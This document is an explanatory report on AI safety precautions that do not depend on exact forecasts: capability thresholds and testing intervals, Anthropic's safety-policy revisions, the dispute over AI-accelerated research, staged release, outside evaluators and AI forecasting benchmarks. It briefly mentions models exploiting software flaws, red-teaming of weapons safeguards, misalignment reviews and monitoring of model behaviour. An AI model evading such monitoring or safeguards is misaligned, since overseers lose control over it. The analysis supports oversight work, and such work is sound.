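The evidence for an acceleration is also disputed. Soon after METR's report, OpenAI published richer data on its own research. The data showed only a small increase in OpenAI's rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. People who trust those figures over Anthropic's have less reason to support limits on AI that improves AI. But the disagreement barely affects the case for restricting Mythos Preview and Astra, because Anthropic and OpenAI had seen those models find and exploit previously unknown flaws in real software.

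## Precautions that do not depend on a correct forecast

A developer can prepare for a dangerous capability without knowing when it will arrive. It can decide in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards, release each new model to a few users first, or let outsiders examine its research. Forecasters can limit the damage from a surprise by recording their predictions, checking them often and allowing for a break in the trend. These precautions still require some judgement about the future, such as how much a model could improve before the next test, but they can tolerate much larger errors than a plan built around a single date.

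### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. For example, a company might promise that if a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the company will block such requests and protect the model from theft before releasing it. The rule works equally well whether a model reaches that level in 2027 or 2035, so people who disagree about the date can still agree on the rule.

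Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The safeguards came in levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels.

The policy had some success. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic implemented its third level of safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar frameworks, and some states wrote the idea into law. But the policy did not bring agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it.

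### How often to test

A model can also pass a threshold between two tests. If its time horizon doubles every *d* months and the company tests every *T* months, then:

growth between tests = 2^(*T* ÷ *d*)

If the company tests every six months, the horizon grows between tests by a factor of about 1.8 when it doubles every seven months and about 2.8 when it doubles every four. The company therefore has to act before the model reaches the dangerous level, and it has to act earlier when the pace is faster.

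| What the margin has to cover | Growth, 7-month doubling | Growth, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Three months between tests | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Six months between tests | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Six months, plus three to install safeguards | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| Six months, plus a jump worth six months of progress | 3.3 times | 8 times |

Suppose a company thinks a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, and it tests every six months. At the slower pace, it should add safeguards once a test shows 22 hours. If the pace then rises and the company keeps the same trigger, a model that tests just below 22 hours will pass 40 about three and a half months later. The company will then use the model without the safeguards for another two and a half months, until the next test shows about 62 hours. To keep the old margin, the company would have to test every three and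 a half months.

Measurement error can matter even more than the interval between tests. The upper end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. To cover an error that large as well as six months of fast growth, the company would have to act when a test showed a time horizon of about two and a half hours, and nearly every alarm would be false.

A company could instead test after a fixed amount of progress, so that the time between tests adjusts to the pace. If it tested whenever its best model gained five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would test every four months when progress was 15 points a year and every two months if that pace doubled. However, a general index might barely move when a model improves sharply in one dangerous field.

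Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, and reviewing a report also takes time. METR's review of the August report came 113 days after the date the report covered. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown by a factor of 1.9 over those 113 days.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the old version, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better.

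The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, which outside experts are supposed to review.

Anthropic said it had always expected that some of the later safeguards, such as stopping a foreign state from misusing its models, would be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped governments would see the danger by then and help. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky also argued for the change. He had earlier promoted if-then commitments, and he joined Anthropic after it made the original promises.

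Zvi thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on in important decisions, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly before it had to break the old rule. In a second post on the details of version 3.0, he calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

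The exception for competitors has some justification, because a company that stops alone loses money and influence, and a rival may create the same danger a few months later. But the exception also weakens the policy when a whole industry advances at once. OpenAI had a model with cyber abilities well above the trend about five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. If several companies reach a threshold that close together, each can cite another as its reason to continue.

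Anthropic has met at least one goal that it was free to abandon. In February it set a target of finding ways around its own weapons safeguards as effectively as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it used an automated system to reach the target on 6 October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal did not require it to delay a product.

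### The dispute over faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has proved especially hard to apply. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and clarified the wording in version 3.1.

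Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends on how the threshold is read. If it refers to researchers' productivity, Kwa's July estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output would already have put Anthropic over it. That increase was not enough if the threshold refers to the company's progress, which speeds up less than its researchers' work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Zinner explains that Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says Claude Mythos 5.2 is not close to doing. The other is to "observe or expect" the pace of progress to double, which under the policy means making as much progress in one year as "one would see in two years at baseline".

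The second route applies only if automation, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two, and its 2 November prospectus still said the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. METR published its findings three days later. Ajeya Cotra compared them with the policy and wrote, as quoted by Zvi, that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed".

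Most of the researchers involved in METR's own review, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the line by 15 July. Even if they are right, Cotra could still be right about the autumn.

The choice of baseline could also explain part of the disagreement. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is almost double the earlier pace. But if AI supplied 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.18 times the earlier pace without AI, and 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. For AI to double the pace Anthropic would have had without it, while still supplying 80% of the extra progress, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier pace. METR would not have been surprised by a figure that high.

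The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the acceleration itself may be smaller. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which would bring a one-off gain. Allowing for this, Ord finds that test scores have risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before, well short of the line on either baseline. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Both points can be true, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

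Anthropic settled the question for its own purposes with its declaration of 10 November, which it based partly on what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not specify which models, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It had also given METR forecasts for a future model but did not let METR publish them.

Anthropic had good reason to rely on expectations. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the company has already done the research that produced the models. In its first prospectus, filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. If the company's own staff recognised the change late, a rule based on measured results will also trigger late. But including expectations made Anthropic's safeguards depend partly on a forecast again.

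Crossing the line did not automatically stop any work. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and much stronger security. In the filing, the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications". It did not announce its pretraining delay and 14-day waiting period until 30 November.

A single threshold at two also makes too much depend on a small difference. The 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's August data fell short by 0.03, far less than the uncertainty. If Anthropic had attached some safeguards to an acceleration of 1.25, more to 1.5 and the rest to 2, an error of that size would have mattered much less. The company would also have had less reason to argue over whether it had crossed any one threshold.

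### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that releases a model in stages does not need to predict what problems will arise. It gives the model to a small group, looks for problems, and then admits more users. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way, and OpenAI did the same with the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

A small trial can reveal common failures but not rare ones. If a model completes 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the serious failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, provided that later tasks resemble the early ones. At a million tasks a day, this could still mean 3,000 serious failures a day. If the developer expands to only 10,000 tasks, it should expect at most about 30 serious failures, and it can stop before expanding further.

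The early users in a staged release may not resemble the later ones, however. Trusted companies looking for security flaws will not show how criminals would use the same model. Staged release also does nothing about risks inside the developer, where employees may already be using the model to build its successor. And the extra time it provides runs out once a competitor releases a similar model.

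### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check whether a company has applied its own rules honestly, and sometimes they notice a danger that the rules leave out. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked in its argument that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it, and recommended indicators that would give earlier warning. By November, this kind of acceleration was Anthropic's main reason for declaring that it had met its threshold.

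Evaluators' usefulness depends on what they can see and publish. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. But if a company can veto a review, readers cannot know whether the reviews they see are typical of those it received.

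In its longer investigation of Anthropic's research, METR saw much more but had to leave out most of its best evidence. It published a table showing which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see how much was missing, but not whether the missing evidence supported the conclusion.

In September, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading AI companies. According to KSL, Altman also supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's investigation was separate from this plan but showed why it was a good idea.

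An evaluator based permanently at an AI company could notice a jump soon after a training run, instead of waiting for the next risk report. She would also see how the company uses a model before release, which tests on finished products cannot show. But she would depend on the company's goodwill, and might not be able to publish what she sees or stop a dangerous project. A small team can also examine only a fraction of the work. The present commitments are voluntary, and a legal right of access, with protected channels to a regulator, would address some of these problems.

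### Better forecasting practice

Forecasters preregister a prediction by recording it before the result is known, with clear rules for scoring it. This stops people from remembering their past views as more accurate than they were. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited anyone to record predictions about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion, and how much AI speeds up work. Eli Lifland, who judged the outcomes of the 2025 round's questions and chose the scoring method, kept his own entry anonymous on the leaderboard.

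Three of his colleagues placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in that round. Daniel Kokotajlo's 41st place understates his accuracy, because he answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Among the 138 people who had also answered by then, he came 8th. Organisers should therefore record when each person made a forecast and compare people who had the same information.

Accuracy in the 2025 round hardly depended on when people expected human-level AI, so a good score over one year is little evidence that a forecast for 2030 is right. Preregistration can expose errors within a year or two, but it cannot quickly show who is right about a distant milestone.

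Forecasters can also update more often, for much the same reason that developers should test more often. An annual forecast of a quantity that doubles every four months can be off by a factor of eight before its next revision. Frequent revision risks overreacting to noise. Forecasters can reduce that risk by writing down beforehand which results would change their minds and by how much. Benjamin Todd did something similar when he named the time horizon that Mythos should have if it was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied.

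Following several indicators helps only if one can be wrong without the others being wrong too. METR's 50% and 80% time horizons come from the same attempts at the same tasks, so their agreement adds little evidence. Revenue, a benchmark index and records of how AI performs at work are more likely to be wrong for different reasons. When they disagree, a forecaster should look for the cause before averaging them.

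Assigning a probability to a break in the trend can greatly widen a forecast without moving its median much. Suppose an AI system has a 12-hour time horizon, and a forecaster expects the horizon to keep doubling every seven months, with a typical error of 0.4 doublings after a year. Her median forecast for a year later is about 39 hours, and she gives a 5% chance to anything above about 62 hours. If she allows a 20% chance that the doubling time has fallen to four months, her median rises only to about 43 hours, but the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded rises to about 116 hours.

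Someone planning safeguards needs the second number, the 20% chance of a break, more than the first. The 20% is a judgement, because the history of technology and the recent AI data imply very different rates of change. But once she publishes it, other people can dispute it, and after enough such forecasts they can check whether breaks happen about as often as she predicts.

Access to internal data could improve forecasts more than any of these habits, because developers see jumps first. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity, the measure it proposed for pacing, had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Such data can show a change of pace without disclosing how the company achieved it.

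Employees could also submit sealed forecasts that organisers open after a model's release. The tournament participant who withdrew because he knew GPT-4's score could have done this. Sealed forecasts would not help outsiders before the release, but they would later show how much the public forecasts had been missing.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could make frequent forecasts cheaply, if they are accurate enough. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, claimed that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the test. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system came from Cassi AI. That system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model check their reasoning.

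ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions concern regularly updated figures, such as share prices or economic statistics. AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions too.

The institute tested whether the systems were less accurate than superforecasters and could not rule out that the two were equally accurate. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. This does not prove that there is no difference. The institute acknowledges that, because the error ranges overlap, the results fit parity better than superiority.

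The comparison with people is also indirect. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so they and the newest systems answered different questions. The institute adjusted statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment had objected to this kind of comparison before the July claim. It also noted that the test leaves out teamwork, revising forecasts and choosing good questions.

In early 2026 Good Judgment could cite a score of 0.40 for superforecasters on market questions against 0.59 for the nearest AI entrant (lower is better), but by July Cassi's system had overtaken them. The objection to the 2024 baseline will stand until the institute completes the new round of human forecasts it planned for the autumn.

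Results on scientific progress are much less encouraging. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. The models had to predict whether an advance would happen, by what method and when.

The models were good at picking the method from four options, and the best of them, GPT-5.4, chose correctly 79% of the time. But it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Its predicted dates were too late by an average of 9.5 months, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 12.6 months. In one case, GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that had appeared in December 2025.

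Part of the delay may come from how the researchers chose the events. Every advance in the date questions had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's knowledge ended in August 2025, so any advance after that point came within seven months. Even a well-calibrated forecaster's dates would look too late on such a sample, because it excludes advances that took longer. This selection does not explain the poor answers about whether an advance would happen.

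The study also tested general-purpose models, several of them old by 2026, while the leading ForecastBench entries are specialised systems with access to current information. In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues let models search for material from before their cutoff dates. The models' forecasts improved but were still poor. Neither study tested whether AI systems can predict jumps in AI capability. For now, AI systems are probably most useful for routine work, such as updating hundreds of short-range forecasts each week and flagging large changes for people to check.

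### False alarms and late action

A threshold can trigger too early if the test is a poor guide to the danger. OpenAI's o3 matched the best virologists on a written test, but AI models from around that time did not help more novices finish the core laboratory tasks. Strict limits based on the written test alone might have been unnecessary. But nobody knew the laboratory results then, so temporary precautions could still have been sensible.

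A simple rule for acting under uncertainty is:

act if probability of harm without the precaution × loss it would prevent > cost of the precaution

Suppose a delay would cost a company $1 billion and could prevent $50 billion of damage. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 2%. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage itself, it gains from the delay only when the chance is above 20%. If the chance is between 2% and 20%, going ahead without the delay is in the company's interest but bad for everyone else, which is a strong reason not to leave the decision to the company alone.

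False alarms do harm beyond the delay. Patients wait longer for medicines that AI might have helped to find, competitors gain ground, and people may ignore later warnings. Combining indicators can reduce this harm. Suppose a real jump occurs in one in ten quarters, and a company watches four independent indicators. Each one detects a real jump 70% of the time and gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary quarters.

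| Indicators needed to raise an alarm | Real jumps caught | False alarms in ordinary quarters | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99% | 19% | 37% |
| At least two | 92% | 1.4% | 88% |
| At least three | 65% | 0.05% | 99% |

Real indicators are not independent, so the benefit of combining them would be smaller. The company can still match its response to the strength of the evidence. One unusual result might be enough to justify extra tests and closer monitoring, which cost little and are easy to end. After a second, the company could limit who may use the model. It could reserve long pauses in training for stronger evidence or a danger that it could not reverse.
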